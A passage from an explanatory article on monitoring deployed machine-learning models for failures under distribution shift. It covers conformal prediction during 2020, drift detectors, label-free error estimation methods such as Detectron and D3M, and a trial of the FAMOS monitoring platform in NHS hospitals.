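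On data from 2020, models became more confident on the tasks where they failed worst. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020. Using a technique called conformal prediction, each model returned a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. After July 2020, the share of sets that included the right answer had fallen by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another. On the tasks with the largest falls, the models' probabilities had become more concentrated on a few answers.

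Lee attributes much of the damage to models that relied heavily on a single input. Some of these inputs were transaction numbers, which rarely recur, so those models might have failed in any year. The study has no pandemic-free comparison period with which to test this.

### Change is not the same as harm

Lee's study also gives the clearest support for the main objection to drift detectors, that they detect change whether or not it does any harm. MMD, the PSI and a third test flagged all eight tasks, including the one where the model's performance barely fell. The correlation between the size of the measured shift and the size of the failure was at most 0.19. It was already obvious in 2020 that something had happened, and these alarms would not have shown an operator which models to switch off.

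Lending has the same problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a score that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed.

Kore and colleagues reply that a hospital can use an alarm just to decide when to pay for a proper check. Doctors' time is expensive, so it makes sense to have them review cases when the inputs have changed rather than every week. This is a good argument as long as alarms are fairly rare. This approach would not have helped the hospital near Perth, where the index was almost always high.

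A more ambitious approach is to estimate the harm itself without outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to predict the first one's errors and raises an alarm when the predicted errors grow. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains another method, Detectron, which trains a critic model to disagree with the deployed model on new cases as often as possible. If the critic disagrees much more often than it would on familiar cases, the old data no longer determine the right answers for the new ones, and the deployed model's predictions may be unreliable. The paper tests versions of this method on heart disease data with only 10 to 50 new patients at a time, far fewer than the detectors in Toronto needed.

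Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid training a critic for each check. Their method, D3M, works in three steps:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer represents a range of plausible models instead of a single one.
2. Take many batches of familiar cases. For each batch, draw a number of alternative sets of predictions from that range and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model.
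3. Do the same for each batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if the highest disagreement exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded values.

For example, if disagreement stays below 12% in 95% of familiar batches, a new batch with 19% disagreement triggers the alarm. This limit sets the false alarm rate at 5% when nothing has changed. Nguyen and colleagues also report few false alarms under harmless shifts, in tests that included hospital records. However, the method needs a model that developers can train by gradient descent, such as a neural network. It would not work with tree-based models like Penn's, or with a commercial product that a hospital can't modify.

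All of these methods depend on assumptions about how the world has changed, and the invented hospital shows why. Before the virus, its model is wrong about 23 of every 1,000 patients. An error estimator trained on that period assigns a 14% error rate to a score of 86%. When the virus arrives and 242 patients have that score, the estimator predicts 46 errors, but the true number is 200. The estimate rises, so it might trigger an alarm, but it badly understates the number of errors. In the version where virus patients replace septic patients who stay home, the estimate stays at 23 while the true number rises to 64, so somebody still has to check a sample of real outcomes.

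Dolin and colleagues point out that such a sample of checked cases can be smaller if it is used to find a change in how common an outcome is, rather than a change in how the outcome relates to the inputs. They suggest drawing the sample from every important group of patients, so that the estimate doesn't depend on whoever is easiest to check.

### What hospitals and regulators do now

Most of these detectors are still research tools. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, write that hospitals frequently rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. They tried a more systematic approach at two large British NHS trusts, using past chest X-rays and two commercial AI products. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

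The platform tracks the images, the AI's findings and how often staff accept them. It checks the findings for a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result, using a cumulative sum chart adjusted for age and sex. This is a sensible size of change to check for, since the odds of a sepsis alert in the 24 American hospitals rose 2.6-fold by the week of day 21. The trial found few changes in the AI's findings, and most of the unusual images had quality problems that staff could fix. These results cover only one trust because the platform had deleted the other's raw monitoring data after 30 days, a setting that would also prevent a hospital from comparing this April with last April.

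At one trust, staff became more likely to accept the AI's findings over three months, although the software had not changed. Luis and colleagues suspect automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine too readily. If they are right, user complaints will become a weaker signal as people get used to a product. Checks that don't depend on users would then matter more.

The FDA's 2025 request for comment suggests that regulators have not settled what those checks should be. Luis and colleagues find no standard framework for which measures to track, and say it is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* adds that the newer statistical methods don't specify what an organisation should do after an alarm. Retraining may not be an option because, as Subasri and colleagues note, the rules don't clearly define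 which parts of a medical AI system may change after authorisation.
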